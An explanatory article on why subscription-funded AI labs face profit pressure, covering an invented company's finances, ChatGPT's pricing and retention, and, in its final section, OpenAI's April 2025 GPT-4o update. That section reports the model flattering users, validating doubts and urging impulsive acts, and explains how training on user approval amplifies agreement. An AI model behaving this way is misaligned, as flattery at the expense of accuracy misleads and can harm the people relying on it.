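# Why subscription-funded AI products are under pressure to make a profit, and what a sharp fall in AI valuations means for the labs

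## How a chatbot company earns and spends money

A chatbot is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best known, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which their developers train on very large amounts of text using specialised chips in data centres. Most people use these products for free, and a minority pay a monthly subscription. The companies that build the models, usually called labs, have spent more than they have earned. Investors have supplied the difference in the hope of much larger profits later. AI shares fell sharply between October and December 2026, and a lab that depends on outside money now has to plan for the possibility that its next round of funding might cost more or be unavailable.

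How much outside money a lab needs depends on a few quantities, which are easier to follow in round numbers than in real accounts. The example here is Marlow, an invented company with made-up figures.

### Income and costs

Marlow has four sources of income. Consumers pay a flat subscription of $20 a month, however many questions they ask. Businesses buy accounts for their employees under contracts that often last a year or longer. Software developers pay to send requests from their own programs to Marlow's model through an application programming interface (API), and their bill rises with the amount of text the model processes. Advertisers pay to reach people who use the free version, so advertising income depends on engagement, meaning how often and how long people use the product.

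The cost that grows with use is inference, which means running a trained model to answer users. Marlow pays for a training run, the computation that produces a model, before the model earns anything, and also pays for experiments that never lead to a product. Inference and training both use compute, the processing capacity of chips in data centres. Staff take part of their pay in shares. Epoch AI, a research organisation, similarly divides AI companies' spending into compute for research and development, other compute, staff, and a remainder that for Marlow consists of marketing and offices.

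Labs often secure computing capacity in advance through compute commitments, which are multi-year contracts that are hard to cancel. Under such a contract, Marlow must pay for the capacity regardless of demand, whereas its compute costs would otherwise rise and fall with demand.

### The monthly result

One line of arithmetic holds most of this together:

monthly result = P(p − c) − F·f + A − R

P is the number of paying users, p is the monthly price each pays, and c is the monthly cost of serving each one. F is the number of free users, and f is the monthly cost of serving each one. A is income from other sources (business, API, advertising) minus the cost of serving them. R is the cost of research, training, staff and everything else that does not vary with use.

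Marlow has 5 million paying users, who each pay $20 a month and cost $8 to serve, and 100 million free users, who cost 40 cents each. Its other income is $40 million a month and costs $20 million to serve. R is $90 million: $50 million for research and training compute, $30 million for staff and $10 million for the rest. The second column below shows the same month if all chat users, paying and free, use the product twice as much.

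| Millions of dollars a month | Present use | Chat use doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions (P·p) | 100 | 100 |
| Serving payers (P·c) | −40 | −80 |
| Serving free users (F·f) | −40 | −80 |
| Margin on other income (A) | 20 | 20 |
| Research, training, staff and the rest (R) | −90 | −90 |
| Result | −50 | −130 |

Marlow's customers like the product more than before, but the company's loss has more than doubled. Ordinary software is different because each additional use costs its maker almost nothing. If Marlow's paying users each cost 50 cents a month to serve and its free users one cent, the same doubling would add $3.5 million to costs instead of $80 million. A maker of ordinary software can therefore welcome heavy use, but at Marlow, a subscriber who uses two and a half times the average costs the entire $20 fee to serve.

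Metered access avoids the problem because developers who double their use also double their payments, so A grows. For subscribers, the company has to limit use, send some requests to a cheaper model, raise the price, or make inference cheaper. If subscribers double their use, halving the cost of an answer would keep the total cost of inference the same.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. Marlow has revenue of $140 million and direct costs of $100 million, so its gross margin is 29 per cent. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) puts the usual figure for software companies at 60 to 80 per cent. After the doubling, Marlow's direct costs reach $180 million and its margin falls to minus 29 per cent.

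Whether the gross margin is positive or negative matters more than how large it is. Growth helps to pay the fixed costs when the margin is positive, but when it is negative, each sale on average adds to the loss. In *How to think about AI company finances*, Lee (2026) cites MoviePass as a warning. In 2017 this American service offered a cinema ticket every day for $9.95 a month. In the first half of 2018 it took in $121 million from subscribers and spent $313 million on their tickets.

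A published gross margin also depends on how the company classifies the cost of serving free users. If Marlow counts the $40 million it spends on them as marketing, on the grounds that free use brings in paying users, its gross margin rises from 29 to 57 per cent while its loss stays at $50 million. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that a reported figure for OpenAI's marketing spending in early 2025 included the cost of inference for free users.

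Marlow could close its $50 million gap by raising the subscription to $30, if churn, the share of subscribers who cancel in a given period, did not rise. It could also close the gap by turning about 4 million free users into subscribers, since each would bring in $12 after costs and save the 40 cents Marlow spends on a free user. Advertising would be enough if it earned 50 cents a month from each free user after its own costs. Cutting R by more than half would also close the gap, but Marlow would risk falling behind competitors' models.

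### Loss, cash and runway

The $50 million is an operating loss, which is running costs minus revenue. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *What is an income statement?* places interest, taxes and various gains and losses below the operating result, and net income or net loss on the final line. Companies often also publish an "adjusted" operating result, which usually leaves out pay in shares. If Marlow pays $10 million of its staff costs in shares, its adjusted loss is $40 million.

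Cash burn is the amount by which the cash a company spends in a period exceeds the cash it takes in. The SEC's *What is a statement of cash flows?* explains that accountants usually start from net income and adjust it for items that moved no cash. Marlow has no interest or tax to pay, so its net loss is also $50 million. Of that, $10 million was pay in shares, which used no cash, leaving $40 million. But Marlow also paid $20 million this month for its own servers, which its income statement will record as an expense over the years in which they wear out. Adding that payment brings its cash burn for the month to $60 million.

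Runway is how long the cash will last at that rate. With $720 million in the bank, Marlow has twelve months. If chat use doubles and nothing else changes, it has about five. A compute commitment can also shorten the runway if growth falls short. Marlow now uses $150 million of compute a month for inference and research combined. If it had committed to paying for $200 million a month, expecting growth that did not arrive, it would be spending $50 million a month on idle chips. Its operating loss would double, and its runway would shrink to six and a half months.

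A company's runway in months is its cash divided by its monthly loss, and management can change both numbers. During the dot-com collapse of 2000, observers used this calculation to predict that the online retailer Amazon would be out of business by December of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon Reports Its First Profit*. Amazon instead closed a warehouse, laid off about 1,300 people and reported a profit of $5 million for the last quarter of 2001.

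That profit also shows how much a company's net result can differ from its operating result. Part of it came from a weaker euro, which reduced the dollar value of Amazon's European debt. Two quarters later, non-operating items lowered the net result instead. Amazon's *Quarterly Report ended June 30, 2002* (2002) shows an operating profit of $1.5 million but a net loss of $93.6 million, with most of the difference coming from interest and other non-operating losses. Operations brought in $4.6 million of cash that quarter. Some young companies raise money through instruments that investors can later exchange for shares. When such a company's value rises, accounting rules can require it to record the increase in the investors' claim as a loss, even though no cash leaves the company. According to Sevilla and colleagues, such a revaluation reportedly made up half of OpenAI's net loss in the first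 half of 2025.

Annualised revenue, or run rate, is recent revenue scaled up to a year, so Marlow's $140 million month becomes $1.68 billion. If Marlow's monthly revenue had risen to that level from $70 million in equal steps over the year, its revenue for the year would have been $1.26 billion. Morningstar, in *How Anthropic makes money*, treats a run rate as a projection and divides it by twelve to recover the monthly figure. The projection holds only if customers stay and keep spending at the same rate.

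### Why the next round matters

Marlow has to raise more money before its twelve months are up. Suppose it has 100 million shares and wants another $720 million. Its valuation is the price of the whole company implied by what investors pay for one share. If they value the existing shares at $7.2 billion, or $72 each, Marlow sells 10 million new ones and the existing owners keep 91 per cent of the company. The SEC (2024) calls this kind of reduction in existing stockholders' percentage ownership, here 9 percentage points, dilution.

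Marlow loses $600 million a year, so its share price of $72 is based on a forecast of future profits. An investor who wants a return of 15 per cent a year needs the share to be worth about $145 after five years. With 110 million shares, the company would then be worth about $16 billion. If buyers pay twenty times annual profit, Marlow must by then be earning roughly $800 million a year.

If Marlow misses a growth target and investors halve the profit they expect, they will pay about $36 a share. Raising the same $720 million then takes 20 million new shares and leaves the existing owners with 83 per cent of the company. At a quarter of the original price, they would keep 71 per cent. The miss has probably lowered revenue too, so the company needs more money when raising it has become more expensive. Founders and staff can fare worse than these percentages suggest, because investors in private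 companies usually buy preferred stock. Its holders are paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold, and they may also be protected if it later issues shares at a lower price.

Borrowing avoids immediate dilution, but the company must pay interest whether or not it grows. At 10 per cent interest, a loan of $720 million would raise Marlow's burn by $6 million a month, and Marlow would still have to repay the principal. Amazon's *2001 Annual Report* records $139 million of interest that year, about a sixth of its gross profit.

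A subscription-funded AI company that spends more than it earns must keep raising money from investors, who check each time whether it has grown as much as its last valuation assumed. It has reason to raise prices, sell advertising or increase engagement well before its cash runs out, because better figures now help it get better terms in the next round. This pressure continues after a stock market listing. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) predicts that public investors will demand earnings growth and wider margins, and that customers' total spending will have to keep rising even as the cost of AI falls.

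### The case for losing money, and its limits

Early losses can still make sense, as Lee shows with an imaginary coffee chain. Each shop loses $5,500 in its first month and breaks even after about a year. The owner opens two more shops at the start of the second year and four at the start of the third, so the chain's monthly loss at the start of each year rises from $5,500 to $10,500 to $14,500. To an outsider, the business seems to lose more as it grows, although every shop is on course to make money.

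Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both suggested that each model earns back its own development cost, and that the company loses money because it is already paying for the next, larger model. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a forum post from May 2026, works this out in units of compute. At a gross margin of 50 per cent, revenue is twice the cost of serving users, so a lab can use half its compute for inference and half for research, and revenue covers both. The lab makes a loss when it expects to need three times as much compute next year and scales its research to match, because research alone would then need one and a half times its entire present capacity. On this argument, the loss goes away once growth slows.

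The argument depends heavily on the margin. Marlow's gross profit is $40 million a month against $90 million of research, staff and other fixed spending, so it would lose money even if it stopped growing. The argument also depends on how long a model keeps earning. Lee's shops keep selling coffee for years, but a rival often overtakes a new AI model within months, so Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models, the most capable ones at any time, to rapidly depreciating infrastructure. They estimate that GPT-5 did not recover its development cost in its four months as OpenAI's leading model. They doubt that this settles the matter, because research on one model helps with the next, and even a loss-making model can attract customers and investors. Still, if a lab must keep replacing its models to hold its customers, a good part of its research spending is more a recurring cost of keeping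 its current business than an investment in growth.

Defenders of early losses usually cite Amazon. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, told shareholders in 1997 that the company would put long-term market leadership ahead of short-term profit, and later explained why: "Growth spreads fixed costs across more sales, reducing cost per unit". Sales rose from $148 million in 1997 to $3.1 billion in 2001, while accumulated losses reached almost $3 billion by mid-2002. Amazon had its first full year of profit in 2003. MoviePass's chief executive also cited Amazon, but unlike MoviePass, Amazon charged customers for each item and sold its goods for more than it paid for them. In every year from 1997 to 2001, it kept between 18 and 26 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods.

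Chatbot subscriptions lack that last property, and the sums involved are far larger. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's forecast $143 billion loss raises stakes for AI monetization* reports an older Deutsche Bank forecast, from around the end of 2025, that OpenAI would burn about $143 billion between 2024 and 2029. That is nearly fifty times Amazon's accumulated losses, though the two measures are not identical and Amazon's losses date from a generation earlier.

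Amazon could also cut spending when investors lost patience. It had sold convertible debt in February 2000, the same quarter its shares reached $91.50. By the third quarter of 2001, the shares had fallen as low as $5.97. Amazon cut its spending on technology and content by a tenth that year, and its sales still grew by 13 per cent. A lab that cut research by a tenth would save money just as quickly, but it needs that research to produce its next model.

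## ChatGPT's subscriptions: many users, few of whom pay

OpenAI's ChatGPT resembles Marlow on a far larger scale. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI told journalists that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. By those figures, roughly one in twelve weekly users pays.

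### From one paid plan to four

OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Plus for $20 a month in 2023, a few months after it released the free chatbot. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, says in Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) that OpenAI did this to keep up with demand. "We weren't even trying to make money," he says. Running the model took expensive computing power, and a paid plan let OpenAI give more access to people willing to pay.

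In December 2024 OpenAI added Pro, a $200-a-month plan with faster processing and advanced voice tools (ITPro, *'People use it much more than we expected'*). A month later, chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI was losing money on the plan because subscribers used it more than the company had expected (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says he's losing money on OpenAI's $200-per-month subscriptions*). A high flat price can cause this by itself. Few people pay ten times the price of Plus unless they expect to use the product heavily, so the plan attracts the customers who cost the most to serve. Insurers face the same problem, which they call adverse selection, when the people most likely to claim are the most eager to buy a policy.

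OpenAI then launched a cheaper plan, Go, worldwide in January 2026 and promised to keep at least one paid plan free of advertising, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Introduces Lower-Priced Subscription Tier, Ads Coming Soon* (2026). Go costs $8 a month and, unlike Plus, carries advertisements, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). By September, OpenAI also offered a $100 version of Pro. The table below combines Engadget's account of the free plan with OpenAI's August announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), and the voice limits in OpenAI's release notes of September 9 (2026).

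| Plan | Price a month | Everyday text chat | Voice conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-5.6 Luna, no limit on text | Smaller voice model, limited |
| Go | $8 | GPT-5.6 Luna, no limit on text | Smaller voice model, up to 3 hours a day |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Full voice model, up to 3 hours a day |
| Pro | $100 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Full voice model, up to 15 hours a day |
| Pro | $200 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Full voice model, no limit |

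Until August 2026, message limits were one of the main differences between free and paid ChatGPT. In August 2025, free users could send ten messages every five hours and Plus subscribers could send 80 every three hours, according to BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts*. After that, ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model. By June 2026, Plus subscribers could send up to 1,280 messages a day, twice as many as before, but the free limit had not changed. Pam Dean, a subscriber whom Michigan Public interviewed, remembered the free limit cutting her off in the middle of a task. She now pays for both ChatGPT and Claude.

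On August 6, OpenAI announced unlimited text chats for Free and Go users, subject to guardrails against abuse, but kept limits on file uploads, images and other tools. Free users get GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, and can press a button to make it reason for longer. The change removed a limit that had pushed people like Dean towards paying, so OpenAI now has to attract them to Plus with better models and more capable tools. The most important of these tools may be agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In December OpenAI extended Dots, its always-on agent, to Plus subscribers worldwide. Turley expects ChatGPT always to have a free version, but he does not promise one for its successor, an assistant that might cost too much to offer free.

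### What counts as a payer

ChatGPT's paying users rose by roughly 70 per cent between late February 2026 and OpenAI's December announcement, from about 59 million to 100 million. In February, OpenAI reported more than 50 million subscribers on consumer plans. Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), a Russian trade publication's report based on Bloomberg, says the company separately reported more than 9 million paying business users that month. The December figure includes both groups, so comparing it with the consumer figure alone would wrongly suggest that subscriptions had doubled in nine months. Faisal notes that OpenAI has not said how the new total divides between individuals and businesses, or whether it includes education accounts.

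Without that division, it is hard to tell whether individuals have become more willing to pay. In February, ChatGPT had 50 million consumer subscribers, or 5.6 per cent of its roughly 900 million weekly users. If business accounts have stayed at 9 million since then, about 91 million individuals now pay, or 7.6 per cent of weekly users. If all the new subscriptions are business accounts, 50 million individuals still pay, and their share has fallen to 4.2 per cent. OpenAI's business sales are growing, so the true share is probably between the two. Turley said in June that the number of paying users could quadruple, though he expected them always to remain a minority.

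If each free user cost OpenAI 50 cents a month, a figure invented for illustration, 11 free users per paying subscriber would add $5.50 to the costs each subscription has to cover. That would leave $14.50 of a $20 Plus subscription for serving the subscriber, research and everything else, but only $2.50 of an $8 Go subscription. If unlimited chat doubled the cost of a free user to $1, the added cost would be $11 per subscription, more than the price of Go. OpenAI can afford to offer unlimited text only if the smaller model is cheap enough to run or free users bring in money in other ways, such as advertising.

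Free users can also be valuable to OpenAI before they pay. Engadget reports that the company trains its models on free accounts' conversations unless the user opts out. Some free users also subscribe later. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models a provider that chooses between a response that earns advertising money now and a free one that may lead the user to subscribe. In the model, the free response becomes more attractive as competition grows, particularly for users who are already close to subscribing. Competitors can draw people away before they pay, so immediate advertising income counts for less. As an invented example, if a new subscriber is worth $300 in gross profit, a free user who costs 50 cents a month covers that cost with a one in 600 chance of subscribing each month. This holds only if free access causes the subscription, and some of these people would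 have paid anyway, perhaps sooner, if OpenAI had kept the limit.

### Who pays, and for how long

OpenAI's own totals do not show how long subscribers stay. The most detailed evidence comes from Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, a working paper led by a professor at Harvard Business School. They obtained anonymised records of credit and debit card payments from January 2021 to April 2026, covering 174 million American consumers and 114 billion transactions. They used the description attached to each payment to identify money going to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. They could then see, month by month, when each person started paying, stopped, or moved to a competitor.

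People often have several cards, so a subscriber can look like a non-payer if the data include only a card they rarely use. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that the researchers' main analysis therefore counted a person only in months with at least 20 transactions, which reduced the sample to 82 million consumers. The data come from the payments company Fiserv. One of the four researchers is a paid consultant to Fiserv and states that the company did not direct the work.

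In April 2026, 2.9 per cent of these consumers paid for at least one of the four providers' products. 2.4 per cent paid OpenAI and 0.5 per cent paid Anthropic, including some who paid both. People with incomes above $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those with incomes below $50,000, and people under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as older consumers. Almost all paying users had plans costing $30 a month or less, so few bought anything like the $200 Pro plan.

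Bank data point to a similarly small share. The Bank of America Institute found that about 3 per cent of American households paid for AI in February 2026, and PNC Bank put the figure at about 2 per cent. Their estimates of growth over a year differ widely, with Bank of America reporting about 10 per cent and PNC about 155 per cent.

None of these percentages is directly comparable with OpenAI's one in twelve. The Harvard figure is a share of all US consumers, including people who never use a chatbot, and it excludes subscriptions that employers pay for. In a second article, *Harvard Study* (2026), Faisal converts the 2.9 per cent into roughly 6 million people, while OpenAI alone reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers worldwide in February. Most of the remaining subscribers presumably live outside the United States, but some may be Americans who subscribe through Apple's or Google's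 app stores, because the card records may miss those subscriptions.

Retention, the share of new subscribers still paying after a given time, ranged from 20 to 45 per cent after a year. OpenAI did best, keeping 77 per cent after one month, 65 per cent after three, 55 per cent after six and about 45 per cent after twelve, according to Faisal. Anthropic kept about 30 per cent for a year. In the same data, Netflix and Spotify kept about 70 per cent. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) gives a median of 91 per cent for business software, but that figure measures revenue from companies, so it is not directly comparable.

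Churn is the same thing seen from the other side. As an illustration, take a company that keeps exactly half its subscribers for a year and loses the same share of those remaining every month. If m is the monthly churn, then:

(1 − m)¹² = 0.5, so m = 1 − 0.5^(1/12) ≈ 5.6 per cent

A company with a million subscribers and this rate of churn must sign up 56,000 new ones every month, or about 670,000 a year, to stay the same size. Its average subscriber pays for about 18 months.

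New subscribers are much more likely to leave than those who have stayed for a year. OpenAI's retention figures imply that 23 per cent of new subscribers leave in the first month. Of those who remain, about 8 per cent leave in each of the next two months, about 5 per cent a month between the third month and the sixth, and a little over 3 per cent a month in the second half of the year. A surge of sign-ups after a popular release can therefore make revenue look more secure than it is, because many of the new customers will soon leave.

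Other data are more favourable. Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention* also uses card payments, and puts ChatGPT's retention at 89 per cent after three months and 74 per cent after nine. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Plus Has Top Retention Rate Among AI Subscription Services* gives an earlier figure from the same firm of 71 per cent after six months, lower than the later figure for nine months. The results evidently depend on when people subscribed and how analysts define a cancellation. YipitData, which tracks subscriptions through emailed receipts, warns that it may miss some cancellations made directly with ChatGPT, which could make its retention figures too high. Card data can make retention look too low, because a person who switches from paying by card to paying through an app store can seem to have cancelled.

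According to CBS News, PNC's researchers describe AI subscriptions as "getting stickier" and give an average length of seven months. Because many subscriptions in this young market have only just begun, that average doesn't show whether people leave quickly or stay for long. The Harvard figures deserve more weight because they cover a whole year for each new subscriber and compare AI with other services in the same records, but they stop in April 2026, before OpenAI's GPT-6 models and the free unlimited chats of August.

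Some people who leave one AI provider still pay for another, so the provider loses a customer but the industry does not. Sarah Womer told Michigan Public that she rotates her subscriptions because each product has its own strengths. Egan and colleagues found that many consumers pay for more than one service, although this has become less common as the products have grown more alike. They also found that switching rises around major model releases. According to 凤凰网's *哈佛研究* (2026), a Chinese summary of their paper, the share of users switching to OpenAI or Anthropic from other providers or renewing rose by about 25 per cent in the month when the company released a stronger model, and by 23 per cent in the following month. This supports the view that much research spending goes on keeping existing customers.

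### What a flat fee rewards

Each extra message costs the provider money but brings in no extra revenue, so the most profitable subscriber in any single month is one who never uses the product. Over a longer period, someone who gets little out of a subscription is likely to notice the charge and cancel. The provider has to weigh the cost of use against its effect on renewal.

If margin and churn stay constant, the lifetime gross profit from an average subscriber is the monthly price minus the monthly cost of service, all divided by monthly churn. The four example subscribers below are on a $20 plan, and their costs and churn rates are invented.

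| | Forgets to cancel | Light user | Regular user | Very heavy user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of service a month | $0 | $3 | $8 | $25 |
| Gross profit a month | $20 | $17 | $12 | −$5 |
| Monthly churn | 5% | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| Average months paid | 20 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Gross profit in total | $400 | $170 | $300 | −$250 |

Turning the light user into a regular one is worth $130 to the company, even though he costs $5 a month more to serve. His monthly margin falls by 29 per cent, but his churn falls by 60 per cent. Extra use makes a user more valuable whenever it reduces churn by a larger proportion than it reduces the margin. The company loses $5 a month on the very heavy user, so it loses more the longer he stays.

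The crucial assumption is that use leads to renewal, and the evidence for it is indirect. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2026) used online choice experiments to estimate how much money people would want for giving up generative AI. How often people used it predicted that sum better than anything else the study examined, including whether they used it at work or had a paid subscription. People who value a product highly are probably slower to cancel it. But they may use it often because they already value it, in which case getting other people to use it more would not make those people equally loyal.

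The fall in OpenAI's churn over the first year is hard to interpret for the same reason. Subscribers may form a habit that makes them less likely to leave, or the least interested may leave first. Card records can't distinguish between these explanations because they show who renewed but not how much anyone used the product. The best test would be for a provider to encourage a randomly chosen group of subscribers to use the product more, then compare their renewal rate with that of the other subscribers. OpenAI could run this test, but outside researchers cannot.

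If the habit argument is right, a flat fee rewards a provider when users return often and each visit costs little to serve. A direct answer that solves the problem serves both aims better than a long exchange. OpenAI's August update made GPT-5.6 Sol's answers shorter and more focused, which it presented as an improvement in quality. Shorter answers also cost less to produce, so here the user's interest and the company's seem to coincide. In the Michigan Public report, Jeff Hancock of Stanford University makes a similar point about agents. A good assistant works in the background and reduces its user's screen time, which suits a subscription better than advertising.

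A provider can also make people less willing to leave without making them use the product more. Jim Arnold, another subscriber whom Michigan Public interviewed, built a Spanish tutor in ChatGPT and adjusted how fast it spoke and how long it waited for him to reply. He would have to rebuild it if he switched to another product. Nordqvist points out that moving saved conversations, files and ways of working takes effort, and Lisa describes how Google has connected its Gemini chatbot to customers' email and photos. Such features can be useful, but they also keep customers who would otherwise choose a competitor's model. People can also return for bad reasons. For example, sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with people at the expense of accuracy, could help renewals if they enjoy it.

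### Limits, cheaper models and higher prices

Usage limits deal with very heavy users most directly, because they cap what any subscriber can cost the company. But limits that are too low also interrupt the regular users it most wants to keep. OpenAI eases this conflict by offering people who reach a limit a more expensive plan. In September, a Plus subscriber who wanted more than three hours of voice conversation a day could get up to 15 hours for $100 a month, or unlimited use for $200. The $200 plan still exposes OpenAI to the problem Altman described in 2025, but fairly heavy users can choose the $100 plan instead.

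OpenAI can reduce costs without turning anyone away by using cheaper models. In 2025 it switched users to one when they reached a limit, and since August 2026 it has made the smallest GPT-5.6 model the default for Free and Go users. This saves money without losing users if the smaller model's answers are good enough, but otherwise free users may leave before they subscribe. OpenAI also cannot give Plus subscribers a noticeably worse model when a competitor offers a better one for the same $20.

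Raising the price appears to be the hardest of the three. Egan and colleagues built a model of demand from their card data, and Faisal reports its estimate that a 10 per cent price rise would reduce demand by 46 per cent. If 100 subscribers each pay $20 a month and cost $8 to serve, monthly gross profit is $1,200. At $22, only 54 would remain, and gross profit would fall to $756. If people responded just as strongly to a price cut, charging $18 would attract 46 more subscribers and raise gross profit to $1,460, but competitors could cut their prices too, which would remove much of the gain. The 46 per cent estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but even if the response were half as strong, raising the price to $22 would lower gross profit in this example.

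This price sensitivity helps explain a plan like Go, which lets OpenAI charge less to people who would not pay $20 without lowering the price for those who do. OpenAI then has to keep Plus subscribers from switching to Go, and Plus gives them reasons to stay by offering better models and no advertising. Egan and colleagues expect competition to keep prices low unless one company's models become clearly better than the rest. Consumer subscriptions still brought in about 60 per cent of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, down from about 75 per cent in 2024, so weak control over their price affects most of its income.

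Yumei Dou of the investment firm InAI Capital told Lisa that flat subscriptions are "squeezed from both sides", because close substitutes hold the price down while each customer's use is rising quickly. Agents could add to the pressure, since a program that works while its owner is asleep can use far more computing power than a person typing questions. In March 2026 Altman suggested that companies might one day sell AI the way utilities sell electricity, charging customers for what they use. That would end the losses on heavy users, but it would also give everyone a reason to hesitate before each request, making it harder for new customers to form the habit that keeps them paying.

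## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: how training on user approval produced flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. It explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A New York Times article that November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The three accounts mostly agree on what OpenAI changed but differ on how clearly its staff had warned it.

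### From release to withdrawal

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. For the April update, engineers produced many versions of the model and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their behaviour with that of other users. One version, which staff called HH, did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

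Model Behavior, the team that looks after ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH by hand. One member said the team found that HH felt off because it dragged conversations out and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. However, three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

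OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before launch, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. All its other evaluations looked good, and management trusted them over misgivings that the testers could not quantify. The newsletter Interconnects AI expressed some sympathy for that choice, because it can be very hard to say what is wrong with a new model and "relying on qualitative judgments feels risky".

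OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Sam Altman announced that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users immediately complained. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Some effects were more worrying. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

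By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published its first explanation on Tuesday, April 29, and a second on Friday, May 2.

In its first post, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In the second, it identified a specific change, a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

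GG, the version that OpenAI restored, dated from late March and was also rather flattering. Altman admitted that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was among them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the previous version.

### How approval becomes agreement

The last training stage OpenAI describes is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. People cannot rate every answer, so developers usually collect a limited number of human ratings and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. They then train the chatbot to score as highly as possible with the reward model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

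If the people giving ratings slightly prefer agreement, the reward model treats agreement as a sign of quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of such problems, says this happens because reward models struggle to tell real help from mere agreement. The final training step can then turn the raters' slight preference into a strong tendency to agree, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains formally.

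A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how. A user describes a bad plan, and the model can answer truthfully or flatter him. Before this training it flatters one time in five. Raters who see both answers choose the flattering one 55 per cent of the time. A standard reward model turns their choices into a difference in reward:

gap = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

The training process maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, and β sets the size of that penalty. The odds of flattery then become:

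new odds = old odds × e^(gap/β)

The old odds are 0.25, or one flattering answer for every four truthful ones. If β is 0.1, the new odds are about 1.9, and the model flatters 65 per cent of the time. If β is 0.05, it flatters 93 per cent of the time. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, and only a small majority of their choices favoured flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes limiting this effect by allowing training to change the model in other ways but not to make it more sycophantic than it was at the start.

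OpenAI used several rewards at once, so the result also depended on the weight given to each. In a second invented example, the main reward measures accuracy and usefulness, and the approval reward predicts whether the user will press thumbs-up. The truthful answer scores 0.80 on the main reward and 0.50 on approval, while the flattering answer scores 0.60 and 0.85.

| Weight on approval | Truthful answer | Flattering answer | Higher score |
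|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | Truthful |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.65 | Truthful |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.70 | Flattering |

The flattering answer scores higher than the truthful one once approval has about 36 per cent of the weight. Suppose two teams each make a change that moves 20 per cent of the weight to signals favouring agreement. Each team tests its own change and finds that the truthful answer still scores higher, but when the company combines the two changes, the model starts to flatter. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, though neither post gives the weights.

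A thumbs-up also records only what someone thought of an answer at the time. A user who hears that his business plan is excellent may give the answer a thumbs-up that afternoon and lose his savings a year later, but the company's data will still show a satisfied user. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The A/B tests could not make up for this weakness because they relied on much the same information. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. HH had been trained partly to win approval, so its success in these tests was poor evidence that it was good for its users.

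### Usage goals inside OpenAI

In early 2023, OpenAI hired a company to start tracking how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial at the time because some colleagues did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

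The company calls its aim "healthy engagement", and a spokeswoman said it looks at whether people return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That is a fair assumption about people who use it to get something done, but a return rate also includes people who come back for the praise, without separating the two groups.

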